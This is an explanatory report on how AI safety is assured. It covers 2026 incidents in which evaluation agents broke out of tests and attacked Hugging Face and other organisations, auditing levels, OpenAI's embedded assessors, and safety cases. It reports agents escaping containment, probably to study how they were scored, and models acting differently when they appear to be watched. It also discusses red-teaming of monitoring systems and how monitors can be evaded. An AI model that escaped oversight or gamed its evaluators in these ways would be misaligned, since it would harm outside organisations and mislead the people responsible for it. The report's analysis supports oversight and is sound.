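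Between 11 and 13 July, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had joined the attack.

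Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. The cases went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

These events refute the claim that the tests were contained. They are weaker evidence about the products on sale, because testers often switch off a model's usual safeguards to see what it can do without them. A model instructed to attack a practice target may also fail to detect that it has reached a real one. The events also do not directly contradict Anthropic's earlier conclusion about Mythos Preview, because Mythos 5 is a later model.

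For estimating a failure rate, the 700 agents are closer to one event than to 700, because they were working in the same evaluation and influencing one another. The event was a bad one, and it shows that we may learn little from a fault in one agent about what hundreds of them will do together. Estimating the rate would also require knowing how many similar evaluations had run without trouble.

Hugging Face announced the attack on it before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely source, which counts against OpenAI's monitoring. Anthropic reported its own breaches, which is to its credit, but some were more than two months old. A developer that has disclosed no incidents is not necessarily safer than either company, since it may not have looked for any.

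METR also thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. If so, the incident casts doubt on the test result as well as the claim of containment, because a high score may reflect an agent's skill at studying the scorer instead of the ability the testers meant to measure.

Anthropic has since made its test environments more secure. It has paused many evaluations that give models internet access, and it monitors the remaining web-search tests in real time. These precautions are reasonable, but they make the tests less like real use, because customers' agents have internet access. For now, Anthropic has less evidence about how its models behave in the setting where they recently caused harm.

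### From incidents to an operating record

Real use avoids several of these problems. Nobody has to guess what customers will do, and a model that treats the situation as real is correct. AI companies also accumulate operating experience faster than any carmaker could. If people use a model 100 million times in a day and it causes no serious harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 serious harms per 100 million uses.

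That limit holds only if the company would hear about every harm. If it learns of one case in a hundred, the limit rises to 3 in a million, or up to 300 cases a day. Someone misled by a chatbot about a medicine may never find out, and someone who used one to plan a fraud will not report it. Road crashes are much easier to count because they leave damaged cars and usually involve a second driver.

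Even for cars, a crash count is not enough to judge safety without the number of miles driven. American rules require operators of self-driving cars to report crashes but not mileage. The IIHS researchers found 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise cars and 10 involving Zoox cars, but without mileage for either company, they could not tell whether its safety record was better or worse than Waymo's. Zoox may have had fewer crashes than Cruise only because its cars drove less.

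The choice of units also matters. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. An operator or careless critic who compared the operator's rate of crashed vehicles with the lower figure would make its cars look much worse than they are. For AI agents, companies could rank differently on incidents per conversation, per hour of work and per customer, so the unit should be fixed before anyone sees the results.

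A duty to report keeps companies from choosing which incidents to count. Waymo must send its crash reports to a federal agency that can investigate gaps, which makes its figures more credible than a voluntary list of crashes would be. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their July incidents, but readers cannot assume those accounts are complete. OpenAI also took weeks to notify Australia of the Medicare breach.

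Incident counts can be compared over time only if the definition of an incident also stays the same. Until an amendment to the reporting rules took effect in 2025, operators of self-driving cars had to report even a scrape while entering a car park. If their crash counts fell afterwards, part of the fall came from the rule change.

Finally, the record has to separate software versions, because passengers ride in the current one. Waymo combines data from all its releases because smaller samples would give less certain results. Suppose its older software had driven 250 million miles with 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, and the newest had driven 20 million with 2.5. The combined rate would be 0.65, close to the figure Waymo actually reports, and would hide a fivefold increase in the crash rate. Nothing suggests this has happened, and Waymo tests each release separately.

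AI developers replace their models much faster, sometimes within weeks, and can change a model's instructions or safeguards without renaming it. This need not matter much for common harms, since a heavily used version builds up a useful record in days. However, a version may be replaced before its record is long enough to measure rare harms. A developer could then pool the records of several versions, as Waymo does, but it would have to show that the changes between them were unlikely to affect the harm in question.

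## Independent examination: what outside assessors can add

An outside assessor can study an AI developer's training logs and other internal records under a confidentiality agreement, then explain their contents to a committee that could not obtain or interpret them itself. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives reasons for inviting such assessors, including validating the company's safety claims and catching what its staff have missed. Assessors can do this only if they are able to find faults and free to report them.

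### Six parts of independence

"Independent" can be as vague an assurance as "safe". For a laboratory that examines the heater, it breaks down into six questions, most of which somebody could answer by reading the contract:

- Who picks the laboratory, and who can replace it?
- Who pays?
- What may it see?
- Who sets the questions?
- Who decides what it may publish?
- What happens if the result is bad?

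The first two matter because an assessor that wants more work has a reason to be lenient. Boeing employed the people who checked the 737 MAX on the government's behalf. In Gujarat, auditors reported far more truthfully after a reform that, among other changes, stopped plants from choosing and paying them. An assessor that charges nothing can still depend on a company if it needs the company's permission to assess it again.

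The next two questions can matter even if the laboratory is honest. Suppose an unsafe heater has one faulty part out of ten, and the laboratory always recognizes a fault in a part it examines but has time for only three. If it picks the three at random, it will miss the fault 70% of the time, so a clean report raises a buyer's confidence in the heater's safety from 50% to 59%. If the maker picks them and knows which part is faulty, the laboratory does the same work, but its report will be clean whether or not the heater is safe, so the buyer's confidence should stay at 50%.

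A good report is weaker evidence if the maker can suppress a bad one, just as one published success was weaker evidence when a company had run five trials. It helps if the maker announces the examination beforehand, because people then know to expect a report.

Britain's AI Security Institute can't block the release of a model it considers dangerous. Buyers may still learn of the danger from an unfavorable report, but the institute relies on others to act on it.

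### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe how such examinations could work for the most capable AI systems. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep, secure access to non-public information. Because the definition includes outside standards, a company could not pass just by claiming very little.

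They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell a reader how far to rely on an audit.

| Level | Time and access | What a reader can conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, and some internal information | Standard tests found no glaring problem in this system | Practice may differ from the documents, and the company may be hiding something |
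| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal documents, samples of training logs, interviews across departments | In the areas examined, the company ran its tests as described and followed its own procedures | Problems in areas nobody sampled, undisclosed training, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to the models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, and any major undisclosed training run, would have come to light | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
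| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company is complying even if it has tried hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At the first level, a laboratory would test the current heater and mostly believe what the maker told it. At the second, it would also rerun some of the maker's tests and interview the engineers. At the third, it could read any of the maker's files. At the fourth, it would assume that the maker might keep a second set of complaints somewhere else.

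AAL-1 auditors largely take a company's statements at face value, so their report is useful to someone who thinks the company is honest but may have missed something, and of little use to someone who suspects it of lying. AAL-2 auditors should be able to detect a company that publishes only its favourable test results, because they also see records of its other results.

Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 costs $1 million or more, and the higher levels cost several million a year. In January 2026 they described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a baseline for frontier AI. They recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies and considered the two highest levels not yet feasible.

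They also warn that an auditor's accurate findings about what he examined may not hold for the whole company. A developer's main product may be well controlled while an internal tool with wider permissions is not. The developer may change a filter the week after the audit. Its public service may be hard to break into while its model weights are poorly guarded. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, and findings to lapse when the facts behind them change.

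Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said in a briefing that developers often run models internally without the safeguards they use in public (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that safeguards were off when their agents broke out of tests in 2026.

Several people who helped write or review the auditing proposal work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would probably get some of the auditing work. That is a reason to be cautious about how much auditing the proposal recommends. It is less of a reason to doubt the proposal's account of what auditors would miss at each level, since those limits make audits look less useful.

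### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier developers, partly so that people could verify a slowdown. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Amodei said that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this and spoke of "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

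This would be a large change from how assessors had mostly worked. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could question the finished model and read its raw reasoning. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve what it published. METR disclosed these terms in a note at the top of its post so that readers could take them into account. Readers still couldn't tell whether OpenAI had asked for any changes.

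Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that examining a finished model shortly before release could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover everywhere it runs. Apollo, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote the paper. But the July attacks support its argument, because the agents did their damage during an internal evaluation.

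There is some evidence that deeper access leads to firmer conclusions. In a June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) said that the access and breadth of one project let it state a bound on risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. METR was assessing its own work in a report written for its financial supporters.

METR has also published a plan for what should come next. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* divides the work into three assessments:

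- **Alignment:** what a developer's internal incidents reveal, and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misbehaviour.
- **Control:** whether the developer's agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
- **AI research:** how much automation is speeding up the growth of the developer's AI capabilities.

Suppressed evidence can make a model's record look better than it is. Suppose a developer penalizes a model whenever a monitor catches it breaking a rule, and recorded violations fall from 40 a week to two. The model may have stopped breaking the rule, or it may have learned to break it where the monitor doesn't look. An assessor couldn't tell which from the weekly count alone, and would want to see how the developer trained the model and compare earlier versions.

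According to Mother Jones, METR said in October that people running independent experiments on unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. That access would include the training code and the company's simulation tools.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside them.

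| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including what OpenAI's own monitors may have missed | One training run; a second assessment, of monitoring, still needs an agreed scope |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; agreed models and periods |
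| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models and tests |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

(Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.)

OpenAI chose the four organizations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI provides the computing power, equipment and desks. METR also accepts no compensation for its risk assessments and model evaluations. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, so METR can afford to refuse fees.

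Goodfire is a harder case. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Such work may make models safer, but a committee should not treat it as an outside check on OpenAI until it sees what Goodfire publishes.

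According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says assessors will receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that Apollo will be able to question intermediate versions of models and see training results and, where available, the models' reasoning. OpenAI can withhold material if providing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not because it might look bad.

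OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That could discourage the employees most useful to hear from, since someone who thinks the company is hiding a problem may not want it to know they said so.

METR sets its own priorities within the selected training run, which partly addresses the concern about who chooses what to examine. But OpenAI limited the first assessment to that run, and acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that this is narrower than what METR proposed. thezvi notes that METR had asked to analyse internal incidents. He also points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is a basic task for an AAL-2 auditor.

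Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can see it before publication and ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say publicly if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also report which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined.

However, Transluce isn't allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it has access to at least one. The public will therefore learn nothing directly from the pilot about models that outsiders can't test themselves.

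Under an unusual rule, Apollo Research can't publish what it learns in discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the arrangement. This right is valuable because it prevents OpenAI from keeping a refusal secret and lets a committee ask about each one at the next hearing.

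Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. The published terms do not oblige OpenAI to change or delay anything after a bad finding. The committee might intervene, or a customer, regulator or court might act on the public version of the report. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November and that the state's attorney general said 80 incidents showed a "loss of control". Such a plaintiff would find it harder to learn of a fault that appears only in the unredacted report.

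The agreements fall somewhere between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Apollo's four months and the training records go beyond a typical AAL-1 audit, but an AAL-2 auditor would also examine how the company makes decisions and interview staff across safety, security, policy and product. None of the four assessors has an AAL-3 auditor's authority to examine anything it chooses.

### The argument over access

OpenAI has not yet done what Altman promised. Transluce, which negotiated the terms and has good reason to speak well of them, says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system, and that only two of the four seem able to talk meaningfully with employees.

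Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that in his last week there he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to do this after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. According to thezvi, Balesni was one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. Their main complaint matches Transluce's description of its own terms, though the three may have a grievance. thezvi also worries that the firings will discourage other employees from speaking openly to the new assessors.

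OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not on the approved list. After the pilot, Transluce and OpenAI intend to conduct a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, though they have not settled the details. Until then, OpenAI decides whether to grant each request for more access. An assessor that wants the second assessment has some reason not to offend the company during the first, even if the company isn't paying it.

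The companies have reason to worry about security, because an assessor with access to secret material gives thieves another target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information. Fear of theft is a good reason to make assessors use OpenAI's equipment on its premises, but a weaker reason to keep them out of Slack while they are there. OpenAI could have other reasons to restrict Slack, such as protecting legal advice or private messages about staff, but it could exclude those channels and open the ones about safety.

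Working on a company's premises can make auditors less independent. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors would go to Friday staff drinks and find it hard to criticize people who had become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita at Newcastle University, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Apollo, which will now assess OpenAI, has already worked with the company to test its methods for preventing scheming.

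Yet Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people more than to documents, because nobody can make sense of a million files without someone to explain them. Assessors can't avoid this tension completely. OpenAI's protocols have a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, both of which Brundage and colleagues also recommend. Rotating assessors might help too, although rotation alone was not enough in Gujarat.

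The models may also behave differently with insiders. Transluce reported in August that frontier models adapt to who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. An evaluator who works from OpenAI's offices on OpenAI's devices could easily look like an employee, so he may see slightly better behaviour than customers do.

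There is also a shortage of people who can do this work. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team, and Apollo's six researchers can't do that at a company the size of OpenAI. Giving assessors more access would not solve this by itself. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents.

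The best argument for accepting limited access is that it has already allowed assessors to find faults. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several novel vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system, with similar results. Both companies could then work on faults they would otherwise have had to find themselves. But one or two people found these faults so easily that more probably remain.

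Mother Jones, which discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, criticizes OpenAI for giving each assessor different terms and keeping the final say over much of the investigation. thezvi thinks people should welcome the agreements, which OpenAI signed voluntarily, but also say clearly that they fall short of the pledge. That seems right. It would be a mistake to dismiss the assessors' findings because OpenAI limited their access, or to cite four respected names as proof that outsiders have examined the company.

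### Publishing the evidence first

In September, Ajeya Cotra objected in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that more access would not help an auditor who had nothing definite to verify. Cotra worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation but was writing in a personal capacity. She thinks verification is a valuable role for outsiders, but that current talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature.

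Cotra says that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are far too general to verify, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may only show that the model learned in training to do well on such tests. She concludes that companies and outside investigators first need to produce much more concrete evidence and make it as public as possible.

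Suppose the heater's maker says only, "We manage fire risk responsibly." A laboratory could confirm that he has a fire-safety manager and a thick manual, but buyers would learn little from that. It would be more useful to put heaters in fifty homes, record where people leave them and how hot they get, and publish the measurements. Engineers could then argue about what a safe heater should withstand, and a later laboratory could check heaters against the resulting standard.

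Cotra expects three benefits from publication. Companies could learn from each other in enough detail to copy what works, which is legally and socially difficult to arrange in private. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set standards. Finally, other people could judge whether an assessor was thorough or merely friendly to the company, which they can't tell from a verdict alone.

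Cotra's objection applies better to some of OpenAI's agreements than to others. One of the four claims Apollo will assess, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, is fairly specific. A single clear example would refute it, as long as Apollo and OpenAI agree on what counts as subversion. Another claim is that "strong" evaluations do not elicit subversion. If Apollo's tests find nothing, a critic can always say that they weren't strong enough. METR's assignment is closer to what Cotra wants, since it involves searching a training run for failures rather than confirming a statement about it.

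Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, argue that publication alone can't create justified trust, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. For example, a published description of how a monitor works could help someone evade it. Cotra accepts that assessors will have to redact some material, so they mostly disagree about how much the public needs to see before an expert's conclusion is worth having. Her case is stronger while experts still disagree about how to measure the risk, because a conclusion then depends heavily on who drew it. When the test is settled, such as a pressure limit for a boiler, most people can reasonably rely on the inspector's certificate.

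METR's report on the Hugging Face attack shows the value of disclosing methods. The investigators said they had delegated much of their analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones counts the delegation against the investigation, and it is a weakness. But because the team disclosed it, other researchers know which findings to treat with care, which they could not have learned from a one-line verdict.

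## Safety cases: putting the evidence into one argument

A developer can have test scores, incident records and an assessor's report without having explained why this evidence shows a model is safe enough to release. Engineers in older industries write that explanation down as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A committee that receives a safety case can identify the step it doubts, which it cannot do if the developer only says "we test rigorously".

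### The parts of the argument

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is a record that establishes facts, such as a test result. An argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim, and it is easy to leave out. For example, a heater maker who reports only a surface temperature still has to explain why a towel at that temperature won't catch fire.

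A full safety case starts with one main claim, which should name a harm and a rate. The writers state the context for that claim: who uses the product, for what, and in which version. They divide the main claim into sub-claims that are easier to support, and explain why the main claim follows if all the sub-claims are true. They also look for defeaters, which are reasons that would invalidate a step in the argument if they were true, and answer as many as they can. Some doubt will remain, and someone with authority has to decide whether to accept it.

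*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal start of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. They spread after explosions on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people in 1988. The public inquiry recommended them, and the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 required operators to write them. Under such rules, the regulator sets a goal and the company must explain how its installation meets it. This approach suits equipment too varied for one rulebook, but it relies heavily on the quality of the company's explanation.

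A long argument in prose is hard to check, so engineers often draw it as a diagram. In goal structuring notation (GSN), each claim, called a goal, goes in a rectangle with its supporting claims underneath. A parallelogram between them gives the reasoning, and rounded boxes at the side give the context. A small diamond marks a goal that has no support yet. Circles at the bottom hold the evidence and may contain only references to data or results. "The testing was thorough", for example, is a claim, so it needs a rectangle and support of its own. Feakins and colleagues report that by 2014 three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

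### A case for medical answers

Suppose a company sells an app in which an AI model answers adults' questions about their medicines. A second program, the checker, reads each answer and blocks any that it considers dangerous. The company makes this main claim:

> During its first year on sale, version 4 of the app causes at most one death or hospital admission per 100,000 questions from adults.

A question leads to such an injury only if the model writes a dangerous answer, the checker lets it through, and the person acts on it and comes to harm. The company argues that these happen at most 1 time in 1,000, 1 in 10 and 1 in 10:

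1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100,000

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes a dangerous answer to at most 1 question in 1,000 | Doctors wrote 5,000 questions and found one dangerous answer | Patients leave out facts that a doctor would mention, such as kidney disease | Doctors grade a random sample of real conversations alongside the patients' records |
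| The checker blocks at least 9 in 10 dangerous answers | Testers wrote 1,000 dangerous answers, and the checker blocked 930 | The company built the checker from the same model, so it may miss the mistakes that the model makes | A test on dangerous answers that the model itself wrote |
| At most 1 in 10 people who see a dangerous answer come to serious harm | Of 600 volunteers who saw one, 39 said they would follow it | Ill or frightened people may follow advice more readily than volunteers | The same study with patients |

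These invented results include one dangerous answer in 5,000. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,050, so the model only just meets its limit.

Suppose the company answers the defeaters about patients' questions and patients' behaviour, but never tests the checker on the model's own mistakes. The checker blocked 930 of the testers' answers, but if it has the same weaknesses as the model, it might block only 2 in 10 of the model's mistakes. The app would then cause eight injuries per 100,000 questions, eight times the limit. Without that test, a reader can't rule this out. The other two sub-claims, however well supported, show only that the rate is at most 10 per 100,000.

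The company has not established its main claim, so it should either run the test or claim the weaker figure. The missing evidence doesn't show that the app is dangerous, since the checker may work well.

The multiplication can also give the wrong result, because the mistakes that get past the checker are probably the plausible ones, which people may be more inclined to follow. The volunteers should therefore have been shown dangerous answers that the checker had let through.

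If a reviewer is 90% sure of each sub-claim, and his doubts about them are unrelated, he should be only 73% sure that all three are true. He could also accept every step and still object to the conclusion, because the main claim allows ten serious injuries a day if people ask the app a million questions a day.

### The Nimrod: a case that began with its conclusion

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had most probably reached a very hot air duct.

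The aircraft had a safety case, which should have identified this danger. Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible for it had treated it as paperwork and had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for some thirty years. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had left more than 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, but gave its customer, the Ministry of Defence, the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the safety case without examining it properly.

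If the people writing a safety case would have called the aircraft safe whatever its condition, their conclusion has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it is no evidence of safety. The Nimrod's long service was evidence, but everybody knew about it before the case was written. It was also weaker evidence than it looked, because the air force first fitted refuelling equipment in 1982, during the Falklands War, and the earlier years were a record of the aircraft without it.

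Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases", which would direct attention to what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. They use the term "paper safety" for the failure Haddon-Cave described, in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise used to approve a decision without scrutiny.

### Looking for support instead of danger

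Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, sees a more basic problem than careless paperwork. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that asking people to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. An engineer who has to defend the medical app will look for tests it passes, while one who has to find out how it could injure somebody is more likely to ask whether the checker has the same blind spots as the model.

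Leveson also found very little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, and such evidence is hard to get. Nobody randomly assigns safety cases to some oil platforms and not others. After Piper Alpha, operators also changed equipment, training and management, so a fall in accidents would not show which change had worked. Serious accidents are also so rare that a useful safety case might not prevent one for years.

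Defenders of safety cases reply that someone other than the writers should challenge the argument. That is sensible, but the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, and this did not help. The reviewer also has to spend time on the evidence and be willing to reject the case.

They also recommend an explicit search for defeaters, which are reasons a step in the argument might fail. A company can ask a second team to list them, publish the list, and mark the ones it hasn't answered. This brings the safety case closer to the hazard analysis that Leveson prefers. A long list of trivial defeaters could still hide the absence of an important one, so it matters who writes the list and whether they gain anything by finding a real fault.

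Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated the Hugging Face attack, made a related objection in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025). He thinks AI developers should concentrate on collecting evidence about risk, and that having to argue for safety makes their reasoning worse. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development, so his criticism applies to those written at the end. They have a point, but the Nimrod shows that a safety case written at the end can pass for a proper one for years.

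### Bringing the method to AI

Two papers from 2024 brought safety cases into the discussion of frontier AI. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, described four ways to argue that a model will not cause a catastrophe:

- It is unable to cause one.
- The controls around it would prevent one.
- It could cause one but can be trusted not to.
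- Credible AI advisers judge it safe.

A developer can no longer use the argument from inability once its models can do serious damage. Trustworthiness is harder to test, because models can detect when they are being tested.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Both papers explain how to write a safety case, but neither contains one for a particular model. A committee can therefore use them to decide what to ask, but not as evidence about any product.

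Feakins and colleagues come from the older field of safety engineering and think the AI proposals use the term "safety case" without enough of the method. An airliner is safe to fly, they write, because engineers made good decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the argument. AI researchers often argue instead that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published template in which the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two.

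Their criticism of the missing arguments is convincing. The comparison with airliners is harder to apply, because developers know much less about why a model deceives than engineers know about why wings break. Developers can still record the decisions they make before and during training, such as removing weapons information from the training data.

Feakins and colleagues point out that the 2024 papers recommend safety cases because safety-critical industries already use them, and that this reason doesn't apply if developers don't adopt those industries' techniques. But even if developers copy the techniques exactly, their use in other industries is weak evidence that safety cases work, because few studies have measured the effect on accidents.

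They also draw a safety case in GSN for a frontier model. Its top goal is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Below that, the case covers two dangers, deceptive behaviour and help with weapons of mass destruction, and includes controls for development, deployment and the period after deployment. A reader can follow and dispute the steps. However, the top goal doesn't specify a rate or time period, and the evidence is published research rather than results for one model. The case therefore illustrates a checkable argument but can't support an assurance about a product.

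Lee and colleagues explain why a case for an AI system is harder to keep true than one for a machine built to a specification:

- Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.
- There may be no correct answer to compare its output with, so they argue that it is no worse than whatever it replaces, even if nobody ever certified that.
- A company that builds on someone else's model may not control when that model changes.

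All of these problems could affect the medical app. Its maker might claim that it is no more dangerous than a telephone advice line, even though nobody has measured the advice line's injury rate. If the developer updates the underlying model, the 5,000 graded answers will have come from a version that patients no longer use.

To deal with this, Lee and colleagues propose reusable templates and a safety case that the owner updates with monitoring results. They also suggest a public registry of verified cases, so oversight bodies can compare systems. A template makes it harder to forget the context or the reasoning, but a hurried team can fill one in without thinking, much as the Nimrod team did.

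### OpenAI's conditions for training

On 28 September 2026, the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI called for a requirement to complete "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation should ideally be a safety case. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

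The guidelines are more specific than that phrase suggests. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, they include these conditions:

- Another team member writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the safety case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond.
- The reviewers include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
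- Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
- Auditors get enough access to check the case.
- If a new problem might invalidate the case, such as a security hole, OpenAI starts a plan to pause every affected run.

The dissent report is a direct answer to Leveson, and under the last condition, a safety case can stop being valid. But the dissenter and everyone with a veto work for OpenAI, and a dissenter may hesitate to delay colleagues' work. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi writes that the board and technical staff would ideally have vetoes too.

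He also wants OpenAI to count an incident whenever a model intends or attempts something harmful, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. This could change the argument considerably, because if a model tried to escape forty times in a month and the sandbox stopped it every time, a count of completed escapes would be zero. That count would be some evidence that the sandbox works, but very poor evidence of what the model tries to do.

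thezvi thinks the full list would be a great improvement, but doubts that meeting all of it would make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries in particular about "the enumeration pattern", presumably because a list of known risks leaves out the ones nobody has thought of.

The September statement sets out how OpenAI thinks developers should argue that a training run is safe, but does not make that argument for any run. By 18 November OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and from there to customers. It also says that frontier training now takes place without live internet access and that OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out of the system that contains them, both of which can be checked.

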